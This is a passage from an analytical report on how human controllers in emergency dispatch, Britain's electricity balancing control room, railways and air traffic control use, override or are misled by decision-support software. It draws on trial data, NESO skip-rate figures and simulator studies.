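In the group that saw the alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 flagged calls (82%) did not involve a cardiac arrest. The software flagged only 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest, but cardiac arrests are so rare that these false alarms outnumbered the correct alerts. Out of 10,000 calls, about 66 involve a cardiac arrest, and the software flags 56 of them. It also flags 258 of the other 9,934, so only 56 of its 314 alerts, or about 18%, are correct.

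Even when dispatchers have correctly learned from experience that most alerts are wrong, acting on them can still be worthwhile. If 18% of alerts are right, acting on one is justified when missing a cardiac arrest is at least five times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and made 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches. That is 28 extra dispatches for each extra arrest recognised, but an increase of only 2.7% in all urgent dispatches.

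Besides obeying or ignoring an alert, dispatchers can ask the caller again whether the patient is awake and breathing, which takes a few seconds. The Copenhagen protocol requires this, according to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). The published results do not show how often dispatchers asked again in the 22 missed cases. They may have ignored the alert in some cases, and in others asked and heard that the patient was breathing. Only the ignored alerts would be clear cases of disuse.

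Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, suggest that dispatchers did not trust the software. Besides the false alarms, they note that the alert did not show which words had triggered it or how confident the software was, so dispatchers could not quickly tell a strong alert from a weak one. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from workshops with outside experts and the people behind the system, and nobody has tested it by adding reasons or confidence levels to the alerts.

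The trial had other limitations. The software missed a quarter of all calls because the servers were overloaded, although these failures were spread evenly. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so the alerts may have made them better at recognising cardiac arrests on calls without alerts. The researchers also wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training.

Good trials in this field are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of studies published from January 2021 to August 2026, found only one other randomised trial. That trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), gave Swedish dispatch nurses machine-learned risk scores when there were too few ambulances for the low-priority patients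 waiting. The nurses prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with the scores and 62.5% without them. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues consider the trial at high risk of bias.

If the Swedish improvement is real, timing may partly explain it. The nurses had to rank the patients anyway, and the scores helped with a choice they had not yet made. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation, and the dispatcher might already have formed a different opinion. But the two trials also differed in the task, the urgency and the kind of advice, so this comparison is only suggestive.

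### Who has to answer for the result

Responsibility may also make controllers reluctant to follow software. Amann and colleagues describe the Copenhagen dispatcher as "in charge and responsible at all times", and suggest that dispatchers who could not judge an alert probably relied on themselves instead. Cocchioni and colleagues argue that controllers who bear the final responsibility for safety also need the authority to change the advice, even if the resulting solutions are slightly worse.

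The evidence that concern about blame leads controllers to reject advice is the weakest, because none of these experiments varied who would be blamed for a mistake. Simulators are also poorly suited to testing this. The experienced Swedish controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, but no passengers were at risk and nobody would have had to explain a near miss. With real aircraft, they might have insisted on their own plans, or followed the software so that they could cite its advice if something went wrong.

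Fear of blame can also lead controllers to follow the software. The Copenhagen system recorded every alert, whether or not the dispatcher acted on it, so ignoring a correct alert would have been hard to justify. Dispatchers would probably have faced little criticism for sending an ambulance to a patient who had only fainted. Fear of blame therefore seems unlikely to explain the 22 missed cases.

Railway dispatchers may reject sound advice because they could be blamed for following it. Suppose a tool recommends holding a punctual express for two minutes to save a late local train six minutes. If the dispatcher agrees and the express then gets stuck behind a freight train, the company that runs the express will want to know why. If the dispatcher keeps the planned order, the local train loses six minutes, but it was already late and probably nobody will ask. Advice that helps passengers on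 average can therefore still be risky for the dispatcher to follow. Explaining the calculation more clearly would not change that, but a manager willing to defend the decision might.

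## How can a needless override be told from a justified one?

To tell whether an override helped, someone must work out what would have happened if the controller had followed the software. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has attempted something close to this. It publishes data on the cheaper offers of power that its control room passed over and has spent more than a year investigating why this happens. NESO describes the software as optimisation software, so the findings concern conventional tools rather than learned policies.

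### How the control room chooses between offers

Britain corrects imbalances between supply and demand through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Power stations, batteries and other participants name a price for putting more power onto the grid (an offer) or less (a bid). When the grid is short, following the merit order means accepting offers from the cheapest upwards until there is enough power. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, counts over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, nearly five a minute.

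At that pace, engineers depend on software. An older system gives them optimised dispatch advice zone by zone. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* describes a zone as a group of units, such as North, South or Battery. The grouping keeps the workload manageable and suits the algorithm. Each unit belongs to only one zone, and the zones don't match the areas where power lines are congested.

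The Open Balancing Platform went live in December 2023 and is gradually replacing the older systems. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, it optimises instructions to batteries and small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. The average number of battery instructions per day rose more than fourteenfold between late 2023 and early 2025. An engineer who sends hundreds of instructions at once can look over the batch but can hardly check every price in it.

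### What the skip rate counts

A skip occurs when the control room accepts an offer although a cheaper usable one was available. The skip rate is skipped energy as a share of the energy the control room needed. NESO calculates it for every five-minute period.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example with eleven offers of 1 megawatt-hour each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The engineers need 5 megawatt-hours and accept offers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. They skip offers 3 and 4, which are among the five cheapest, so the skip rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

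Now suppose offer 3 came from a unit providing frequency response, which means it adjusts its output automatically to hold the grid near 50 hertz. Suppose also that the engineers accepted one of the more expensive offers only to get a unit into position for the same job. NESO removes both offers from the calculation. That leaves 4 megawatt-hours to find, and the cheapest remaining offers are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The engineers skipped only offer 4, so the rate is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, even though they made the same decisions in both versions.

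The rate also depends on what NESO divides by. In one breakdown, the control room skipped 2,000 gigawatt-hours, which is 40% of the 5,000 it accepted for energy balancing from units it could reach in time, but about 9% of the 22,600 it accepted for all purposes, including relieving congested lines. NESO's headline rate is calculated the first way, and it still includes units on frequency response.

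| Headline measure | January 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 43% | 32% | 39% |
| Batteries only | 47% | 42% | about 44% |

NESO's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026) set a target average skip rate of 30% for the first half of 2026. The actual average was 31%, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). NESO credits the earlier fall to the Open Balancing Platform and better tools for engineers, among other things. That is plausible, but the improvement has been uneven. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for January to May that were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than a year earlier. By July, the difference was 2.4 points.

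The change in the battery skip rate depends on which months are compared. The average fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*, but the July rate was about 44% in both years. The control room was using far more battery power by July 2026, so the same rate meant 166 gigawatt-hours of skipped battery energy, up from 61 a year earlier.

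A September article by a commercial analyst, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026), was more pessimistic. Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026) reports that NESO accepted 5% of in-merit battery offers in August. This measure differs from NESO's, so comparing the 5% with the July figure would wrongly suggest that battery use had collapsed within a month.

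### What skips cost

NESO estimates that energy skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of its spending on energy balancing in this market. This estimate leaves out units on frequency response, so it does not exactly match the headline rate. It is probably too high, because it assumes perfect foresight and treats each period separately, even though a battery that discharges now can't sell the same energy an hour later. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), a check that NESO commissioned, reproduced the cost calculation exactly but did not examine how NESO had decided which offers were in merit.

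The rate and the cost can move in different directions because the rate measures only the amount of energy skipped. For the same amount of energy, skipping an offer that would have saved £1 adds as much to the rate as skipping one that would have saved £100.

### Following the advice can cause a skip

A skip can happen without an override, and vice versa, because NESO identifies skips by comparing the accepted offers with the cheapest usable ones, not with the software's advice.

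Suppose the grid needs 3 megawatt-hours, and each offer is for one. The North zone has offers at £50 and £60, and the Battery zone has offers at £40 and £45. The advice is to take both North offers and the £40 battery offer. An engineer who follows it pays £150, while the three cheapest offers across both zones would have cost £135. The engineer has skipped the £45 battery offer, a skip rate of 33%, without overriding anything. An engineer who rejected the advice and took the £45 offer instead of the £60 one would have avoided the skip.

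The software may also skip an offer because this saves money overall. NESO describes a power station whose price is attractive in only one half-hour. The station cannot change its output instantly, so it must also produce some power before and after. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it charges £50 per megawatt-hour in the middle half-hour and £100 on either side, while other stations charge £80 throughout. To produce 100 megawatt-hours in the middle, it must produce 10 in each neighbouring half-hour, which costs £7,000 in total. Buying all 120 from the other stations would cost £9,600. The first plan saves £2,600, yet it counts as skipping 20 megawatt-hours at £80.

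For reasons like these, NESO thinks the skip rate cannot fall below about 21%, and the true minimum may be higher. This estimate comes from a simplified analysis of limited data. If it is roughly right, more than half of the skips in July 2026 were unavoidable under the current way of counting.

### What NESO found when it looked for causes

In April 2026 NESO finished testing 25 possible causes of skips. According to its *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, analysts looked for correlations, checked whether changes in a suspected cause came before changes in skips, and compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models. They generally called an effect strong if it moved the skip rate by more than 2% or accounted for over 5% of the energy involved, and weak if it moved the rate by less than 0.5% or accounted for less than 1% of the energy.

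| Effect on skips | Suspected causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Frequency response, reserve contracts, how energy is split between zones |
| Moderate | Dispatch advice, the Open Balancing Platform, wind forecasts, spare capacity kept for the daily peak, failed data links |
| Weak | Individual discretion, difficult system conditions, demand forecasts, limits on how fast units change output |

Two of the three strong effects come largely from how NESO counts units that were passed over. A unit with a frequency response or reserve contract is committed to providing that service, so passing it over may not be a mistake. NESO has already adjusted one version of the measure for frequency response and plans to do the same for reserve.

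The software's own advice had a larger measured effect on skips than individual discretion, so the results give little support to the idea that stubborn engineers cause most of them. But the results don't show that human decisions hardly matter, because comparing individual engineers only picks up differences between them. If every engineer holds batteries back before the evening peak, the comparison will miss the habit, although it may appear under another heading. Keeping spare capacity for the peak did have a moderate effect, and a clear one for some units. NESO also lists the split between zones under "operational discretion", although the zones exist partly to suit the algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the split's strong effect comes from engineers and how much from software.

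NESO's anonymised comparison found only a weak relationship between skips and an engineer's total experience, and a moderate one for people with fewer shifts in the data. Those people may have been less practised, but chance could also explain the stronger relationship, because an average over 4 shifts varies about five times as much as an average over 100.

Some of the other results also look unsettled. In January, NESO rated actions to create extra reserve as a moderate cause and the replacement of lost wind power as a weak one. By April it had swapped the two ratings. The analysis found no measurable link between skip rates and difficult system conditions, yet in its July report NESO partly attributed the summer's higher skip rates to "a more challenging balancing environment". NESO calls many of the relationships intermittent or contradictory. The ratings are useful for deciding what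 to investigate next, but they can't show whether an engineer was right to pass over a particular battery.

### A display that shows how to keep skips low

Engineers now have tools that track the skip rate in near real time and look ahead to show which units to instruct to keep it low. NESO gives these tools part of the credit for the drop in the rate in 2025. They probably cut waste, because an engineer handling several actions a minute can easily miss a cheap battery in another zone, and a display that points it out takes little time to read.

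But the same display can discourage an engineer who has a good reason to pass over the cheapest unit. If an engineer doubts the wind forecast and keeps a battery in reserve, the decision looks wasteful when the forecast proves right. NESO has confirmed that holding batteries back for later reserve needs still counts as a skip.

Batteries in congested areas create a more expensive problem. When a region has more power to export than the grid can carry, NESO may pay a battery there to discharge less. The battery keeps its energy, so its owner schedules it to discharge again in the next period, and NESO has to pay again. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and regards it as a rational response to the market rather than misconduct. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate the extra cost in 2025 at between £58.2 million and £97.9 million. NESO's estimate for energy skips over the same year is about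 £35 million. The two figures cover different actions, so the difference between them is not meaningful, but they show that buying the cheapest option each time can also be costly.

In an invented example, a line stays congested for four half-hours. A battery charges £20 per megawatt-hour to hold back 50 megawatt-hours, and a gas plant charges £30 per megawatt-hour to reduce its output by the same amount. The battery is cheaper in each half-hour, but paying it four times costs £4,000. If the engineer instead pays the gas plant once, for £1,500, the battery can discharge and will have nothing left to sell in the next half-hour. Passing over the battery is then the right decision, even though it counts as a skip. If the congestion lasts only one half-hour, the battery is the better choice, at £1,000. Whether the skip was justified therefore depends on how long the engineer could reasonably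 expect the congestion to last.

NESO confirms that engineers sometimes pass over a battery because using it would raise the overall cost, and that it records these decisions as skips. Kirk Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the control room has made inconsistent decisions about such batteries. From 29 October to 26 November 2026, NESO consulted on possible changes, and its shortlist included using power stations before batteries in congested areas. Such a rule would spare engineers from defending the same departure every time, but it would sometimes cost more, as in the single half-hour.

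NESO set a target for the skip rate, displays the rate in the control room and trains engineers to avoid skips, although Dyke writes that the work on skips "was never about chasing a metric". One of its innovation projects aims for what NESO calls "convergence" between control room engineers and their support tools. Convergence is good if it comes from better advice, but it could also come from engineers giving up sound objections, and the skip rate might fall in both cases. NESO would have to track the total cost of balancing and any shortages of reserve alongside the skip rate to tell the two cases apart.

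### The battery owners' complaint

Much of the pressure to reduce skips came from battery owners. In a 2024 open letter, leading developers complained that the control room was ignoring batteries and using more expensive gas plants. Energy-Storage.news' *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints* reports that, according to the developers' own data, the control room passed over some sites 90% of the time when the network was congested. The developers argued that this made consumers pay more and wasted clean energy.

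According to Energy-Storage.news' *UK ROUNDUP*, NESO responded with four short-term measures, including an updated dispatch algorithm, a published definition of skips and new transparency tools. It has since accepted that skip rates are too high and that its decisions lacked transparency, but maintains that some skips are unavoidable and that no single change will remove the rest. Many consultation participants wanted batteries to have the same skip rate as other technologies. NESO declined to set a target for this, but promised to keep publishing separate rates and to investigate outliers.

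Battery owners are right that the control room skips batteries more often than large gas plants. In July 2026 the skip rates were about 44% for batteries and 26% for large gas plants. The gap does not prove that engineers are prejudiced against batteries, because batteries can respond at short notice and so are worth keeping for later. NESO suggests that this happened in the summer, when engineers may have committed slower plants early and kept batteries back before conditions changed. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because extra power from a battery in a congested area can make the congestion worse.

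One participant in NESO's forum made a better objection. NESO already buys reserve contracts to guarantee that power will be available, so the participant asked why it doesn't buy more reserve if it needs it, instead of skipping batteries. An engineer who holds a battery back on a tight evening may be making the right decision with what is available, but may only have to do so because NESO bought too little reserve beforehand. Blaming the engineer would not fix that shortage.

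### Judging an override afterwards

A fair review has to consider both whether the decision was reasonable given what the controller knew and whether it turned out well. Suppose an engineer keeps a 50 megawatt-hour battery in reserve and buys the power elsewhere for £20 more per megawatt-hour, an extra cost of £1,000. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of a shortage in which the battery would save £15,000. The expected saving is £1,500, which exceeds the extra cost, so the decision is sound. But on nine evenings out of ten there will be no shortage, and the records will show only that the engineer passed over a cheaper battery and spent an extra £1,000.

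A reviewer can't tell from one evening whether 10% was a reasonable estimate. If shortages followed on 10 of 100 similar evenings, it was. If they followed on only 2, the expected saving was £300 and the engineer was too cautious.

Logged reasons would make such reviews possible. NESO plans to equip its future control room with systems that record key decisions and the reasons for them. A useful record would also contain the advice on the screen and the forecasts at that moment. The controller should enter the reason before the outcome is known, since it is easy to think of a better one later. With nearly five actions a minute, engineers can't explain every choice, so they should have to give reasons only for departures from advice that involve a lot of energy or money. Unlike the German railway's count of unfollowed recommendations, even a brief code would distinguish a deliberate override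 from advice that nobody had time to read. Analysts can then check the reasons. If an engineer often enters "held for reserve" when reserve was plentiful, those overrides were probably needless.

Another method is to replay the situation in a simulator, once with the override and once with the original advice. The replay has to cover several hours, because a battery used at 16:00 may be empty at 18:00. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, analysts should repeat the replay many times with different outcomes consistent with the forecast, not just the one that occurred. They should also review some overrides chosen at random, because if they examine only those that ended badly, they will conclude that overriding is usually a mistake.

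A replay can't account for anything the simulator leaves out, such as the connecting bus in the earlier railway example, so reviewers should read the logged reason for the override before accepting the result. In electricity markets, they also have to guess how participants would have responded, such as whether a battery owner would have tried to sell the same energy again.

Reviewers can also compare cases in which controllers overrode the advice with similar ones in which they followed it, but a simple comparison is misleading because controllers tend to override when something unusual is happening. The overridden cases may therefore end worse even if every override helped. Comparing controllers may be fairer. If the rota assigns shifts without regard to expected conditions, controllers who often override will face roughly the same mix of problems over many shifts as those who rarely do.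 Analysts could then compare total costs and reserve shortages on the two groups' shifts. To test the display itself, NESO could switch it on for randomly chosen shifts and compare the same outcomes with it on and off.

Reviewers should be slow to criticise individuals over skip data, because the data can change. NESO's *Skip Rate* (2026) records that the operator reissued all its published datasets in May 2025 to correct inconsistencies, and again in November to fix a bug in how it excluded slow-starting units. If an engineer was criticised for a skip in April, it might no longer have counted as one by the end of the year.

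## When are controllers misled by wrong advice?

A review of overrides leaves out the cases in which a controller should have stepped in but did not. Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the software did not report), and one fault can cause both. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists a failure in which air traffic software can recommend a turn that resolves one conflict but creates another. A controller who orders the turn makes a commission error. If the software then gives no warning of the new conflict, a controller who relies on its warnings will also make an omission error by missing it.

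The best evidence comes from aviation simulators and mostly concerns conventional software. It suggests that wrong advice is most likely to mislead controllers when the tool is usually right, and when they see its proposal before working out their own.

### When software misses a conflict

In two simulator experiments, experienced air traffic controllers supervised aircraft whose pilots resolved most conflicts themselves, while software helped the controllers spot conflicts. The software improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without its help.

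Attention probably explains both results. A controller working by hand has to keep scanning the traffic. With a reliable tool, the controller can scan less and use the time for other work, which is why workload falls. But scanning is also how the controller would find a conflict the tool missed.

This problem may persist in light traffic. In another simulation, software handled some routine tasks for eight retired controllers. It seemed to help in heavy traffic, but the controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when they had the software's help and the fewest aircraft, perhaps because they had so little to do. With so few participants, this is weak evidence at most.

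The type of error also matters. *Separation Management*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), includes an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman with certified air traffic controllers. Rein and colleagues report each result as an effect size, the difference between average performance with and without the tool, divided by the spread of the results. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

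One tool in that experiment was right 67% of the time. It raised no false alarms but missed a third of the events it should have reported, and its effect was negligible (effect size 0.07). Another tool was right 75% of the time. It caught every event, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Its benefit was moderate and statistically significant (effect size 0.49). Controllers therefore seem to have coped better with false alarms than with misses, although the second tool was also right slightly more often. The first tool's average effect may combine a benefit when it worked with a loss when it didn't.

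### Why silence is harder to check than a proposal

Controllers usually find it harder to notice a problem the software failed to report than to catch a wrong recommendation. A recommendation names a train, a line or an aircraft, so the controller knows where to look, but an unreported problem could be anywhere. Twenty aircraft, for example, make 190 pairs, and although most are obviously far apart, nothing on the screen marks the pair the software overlooked.

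The earlier grid example shows how a missing warning can falsely reassure an operator. Two of three parallel lines are in service, each carrying 70% of its limit, so losing one would put 140% on the other. Suppose the software's model wrongly includes the third line, and the readings that would expose the mistake are missing. The model then spreads the same power over three lines, at about 47% each. When it simulates losing one, the other two carry 70% each, so the software lists no dangers. The operator has no proposal to question, even though losing either working line would overload the other.

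The absence of an alert carries some information, and controllers are right to use it. In the figures from the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, the software flags 56 of the 66 cardiac arrests in 10,000 calls. The other 10 are among the 9,686 calls without an alert, or about one in 970, so a routine call without an alert is unlikely to be a cardiac arrest.

But suppose a caller describes strange breathing, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 50% chance of a cardiac arrest. The software gives no alert in about 15% of cardiac arrests and 97% of other calls. If no alert appears, the chance falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.97), or about 13%, which is still far too high for the dispatcher to stop asking questions.

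Even the 13% figure depends on the software and the dispatcher making independent mistakes, but both hear the same call. On a noisy line, the software might miss 60% of cardiac arrests, and its silence would then lower the chance of cardiac arrest only to 38%. Silence is least informative on calls that the dispatcher also finds hard. The Copenhagen trial did not measure whether silence misled dispatchers, because its main comparison covered only calls the software had flagged.

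Silent failures are also harder to find afterwards. An analyst can review bad recommendations in the log, but problems the software never reported have to be found from their consequences. An unreported conflict between trains soon shows up as a delay, but a missed N-1 problem, where a power grid could not withstand the loss of one component, may leave no trace unless that component fails.

There are exceptions. A recommendation based on the wrong objective can look sensible every time, as with the train-minutes tool in the earlier example. And if a controller already suspects that a particular train is in trouble, the absence of a warning may prompt a telephone call.

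### A poor route that came first

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes how experienced airline pilots came to accept a bad plan. Thirty pilots rerouted flights around storms in a simulator. Ten sketched their own routes on a map, and software calculated fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the software for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both functions, and the software also proposed a route at the start of each case.

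The third of the four cases was designed to mislead. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had to get past scattered thunderstorms, some of them too high to fly over. The software first suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms on the forecast map. It treated the forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are unpredictable. The two storms might have merged, so a route further west was better.

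| What the pilot could use | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 |
| Sketching and route-finding on request | 3 of 10 |
| Both, plus an automatic proposal | 4 of 10 |

With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. What the pilots said and did as they worked is better evidence. Nine of the ten who received an automatic proposal explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five and three in the other two groups. Layton and colleagues reject the idea that these pilots accepted the advice blindly.

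The pilots made their mistake when comparing the routes. Several worked out the western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They had no other plan ready, so they went back to the software's without asking how uncertain the weather was around the eastern route. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. The pilots had treated the software's proposal as the default and judged the alternative more strictly.

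The pilots were also under little time pressure, as each spent roughly an hour and a half on four cases. A controller with two minutes might never work out the western route, and so not make even the incomplete check that these pilots made.

The same software helped when its suggestion was good. In another case, the pilots could pass north or south of a storm, and the southern route took about 8 minutes longer and 3% more fuel because of headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who only sketched routes went south, and three in this group had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the 20 who could get a route from the software went north. A control room that stopped using such proposals would lose some good plans as well as avoiding some bad ones.

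The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, whose work planning and monitoring flights from the ground is closer to a controller's. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and found that an early suggestion affected both how people assessed the situation and how they compared solutions. The MAHALO project's recommendation to give advice early therefore has a drawback, because it makes bad advice easier to accept as well as good advice.

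### Forecasts that look like facts

The eastern route looked safe because the map drew the forecast storms as if their positions were known. Predicted aircraft positions are uncertain too. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) points out that any predicted conflict depends on a guess about what the aircraft will do, and that guess becomes less accurate the further ahead the software predicts.

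Suppose two aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart, and a display predicts that they will pass 8 nautical miles apart. One is flying 15 knots faster than the software assumes. If they pass in 3 minutes, the error is at most 0.75 nautical miles and the gap is still safe. If they pass in 20 minutes, the error can grow to 5 nautical miles, and the real gap may be only 3. If the display shows "8" in both cases, the controller can't tell from it that the 20-minute prediction is less reliable.

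Controllers may also pass on a tool's advice without mentioning its uncertainty. In American air traffic control centres, one controller in a pair may plan ahead while the other talks to the pilots. The National Research Council describes a planning tool that shows likely conflicts in red and possible ones in amber. The planner can use it to test a change of course or speed, then suggest the change to the colleague. But the colleague may not learn that the conflict was only possible, or that the tool might have left out the weather. The council warns that a controller who accepts such suggestions without thinking them through could lose situation awareness.

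Having to speak an instruction aloud may give controllers some protection against wrong advice. The council argued that they were more likely to think about an instruction they had to give by voice than one they could send with a keystroke. If so, replacing railway telephone calls with digital messages has another drawback. The argument is plausible, but the council based it on how the work is organised and did not test it.

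### Is an aid that is less than 70% reliable worse than none?

According to a well-known rule, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time does more harm than good. The rule comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, who scored 35 comparisons from 16 experiments by whether people did significantly better with the aid, significantly worse, or neither. The straight line they fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

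This scoring counts a small benefit and a large one equally if both are statistically significant. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis with effect sizes. They dropped experiments without a proper comparison and added three others, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 experiments. They fitted the line d = 7.11R − 4.64, where d is the effect size and R is the share of cases in which the aid is right. This puts their threshold, where the effect is zero, at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%.

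Even this may overstate the case for a threshold. Only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group, and in both, people operated simulated aircraft or drones while doing other tasks. Without these two experiments, the line would never reach zero. The experiments may still be relevant to control rooms, where people also do several things at once, but the participants were students and pilots.

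The share of right answers is also a crude measure, as these results from the review show. A negative number means people did worse with the aid.

| Task and participants | Aid was right | How the aid erred | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight with other tasks, students | 60% | Missed 80% of events, no false alarms | −1.01 and 0.37 |
| The same | 60% | Missed nothing, false alarms in 80% of uneventful cases | −2.23 and −2.37 |
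| Artificial visual search, students | 75% | Missed 25% of events, false alarms in 25% of uneventful cases | 1.02 and 1.84 |
| Baggage screening, volunteers | 78% | Missed 10% of events, false alarms in 25% of uneventful cases | 0.61 to 2.46 |
| Drone operation with other tasks, pilots and students | 80% | Missed 11% of events, 11% of alerts false | −0.33 and −0.02 |

In the simulated flights, two aids were each right 60% of the time, but the one with constant false alarms did great harm, while the one that missed most events had mixed effects that were not statistically significant. This is the opposite of the pattern among the certified controllers, for whom only a quarter of the alerts were false. A few false alarms may do little harm, but constant ones keep interrupting everything else.

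A tool's reliability score also depends on whether correctly giving no alert counts as a success. Rein and colleagues wanted to know if the FAA's own conflict prediction software was good enough to give to more controllers. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. A conflict meant coming within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet, so many pairs never came close to one. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and the software scored above it when credited for correctly ignoring all the harmless pairs, but below it with no such credit.

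The Copenhagen figures vary even more. Out of 10,000 calls, the software correctly flags 56 and correctly ignores 9,676, so it is right 97% of the time. If the correctly ignored calls are left out, it is right in 56 of the remaining 324, or 17%. Whether the software is far above or far below the threshold therefore depends on whether those calls are counted.

The 70% rule is therefore a poor test for control rooms buying software. It is more useful to know how many problems the software misses, how many false alarms it raises, and the consequences of each. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* also reports, from an experiment with 24 participants, that advice on how to separate aircraft can help even when it is sometimes wrong.

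### Can a more reliable tool make the pair less safe?

Across the experiments that Rein and colleagues analysed, people gained more from more reliable aids. But reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the results, so a more reliable aid does not guarantee that the person and the aid will perform better together.

As before, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong and h the share of those that the controller catches. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and not caught is then e(1 − h). If 5% of the advice is wrong and the controller catches half of the errors, 25 errors get through in every 1,000 recommendations. Suppose a new version is wrong only 3% of the time, but the controller relaxes and catches just one error in ten. Then 27 errors get through, slightly more than before, even though the tool has improved.

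This effect has a limit. If the new version were wrong only 2% of the time, at most 20 errors could get through, even if the controller checked nothing. More generally, if the new error rate is below the old value of e(1 − h), no more errors can get through than before. A large improvement in the software is therefore safer than a small one, which may not make up for the loss of attention.

When the advice improves, the errors that remain may also be the unusual ones, which controllers are least prepared for. Better advice may change the traffic too. The National Research Council discusses software that advises controllers on the order and spacing of aircraft approaching busy airports. The software's main purpose was to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, which the council noted would make recovery harder if the software ever failed to give reliable advice.

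A trial in which the advice is always right provides little evidence about h, because the record is the same whether controllers check all of the advice or none of it. The council reported that the landing software had yet to fail in operational trials, and that controllers would presumably have ignored any bad advice it gave. But excessive trust becomes visible only when the software fails and nobody steps in.

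### Do experience and warnings protect controllers?

Bad advice can mislead experts too. The 30 airline pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance. Because all the pilots were experienced, the study can't show how much worse novices would have done. Experts can also resist bad advice. The grid operator who tested ACAT never followed its advice to cut off customers, but that advice was drastic and plainly undesirable, whereas the eastern route looked reasonable.

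Knowing a tool well may protect people better than general experience. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that the work is safe even though the controllers' tools are not completely dependable. Controllers know when each tool is unreliable and how to work around it, which they learn from daily use and from colleagues on the same shift. For example, a controller who knows that a tool predicts climbing aircraft badly can check those predictions and spend less time checking the rest.

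Controllers need time to build this kind of knowledge, and it can go out of date. After a software update, the tool may handle climbing aircraft well but make new mistakes elsewhere, and the controller would then look in the wrong place out of habit. The problem could be worse with a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in many situations at once.

A general warning that software can fail seems not to be enough to protect controllers from wrong advice. A controller who knows that one recommendation in 100 is wrong still doesn't know which one. In all 12 experiments in the review by Rein and colleagues, participants were either told that the aid was imperfect or saw its errors in training, but they still did worse with the aid in nine of the 34 comparisons. The review had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have done some good.

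People who have seen automation fail may still be slow to notice the next failure. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who had expected participants in an air traffic control experiment to become more cautious after the automation failed once. She gave them another scenario with another failure. The groups with more automation may have become more careful, but they still had lower situation awareness than the group with less automation and were slower to notice the failure.

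Training that only shows a tool working well could make controllers more likely to be misled by wrong advice. Controllers learned to use the landing software in simulation, and then by watching its advice on live traffic and comparing it with what they would have done. This taught them the reasons behind the advice, and their confidence grew when they used it for real. Such training builds justified trust in a good tool, but it gives no practice in spotting bad advice. To provide that practice, trainers would have to include some wrong recommendations and some problems that the software fails to report.

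### Evidence from machine-learned advice

Few experiments with machine-learned or language-model advice have used real controllers. The Copenhagen trial and MAHALO did, but neither deliberately gave them wrong advice. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed mostly used novices, often in education, business or leisure settings. Attempts to make people rely on AI more appropriately helped in seven of the studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

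Research on control rooms has a similar gap. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) closely examined 25 recent studies of decision support. Four concerned electric power, three emergency response, two railways and one air traffic control. Only 11 of the 25 involved users in assessing the system. Many dealt with trust, but few measured it rigorously.

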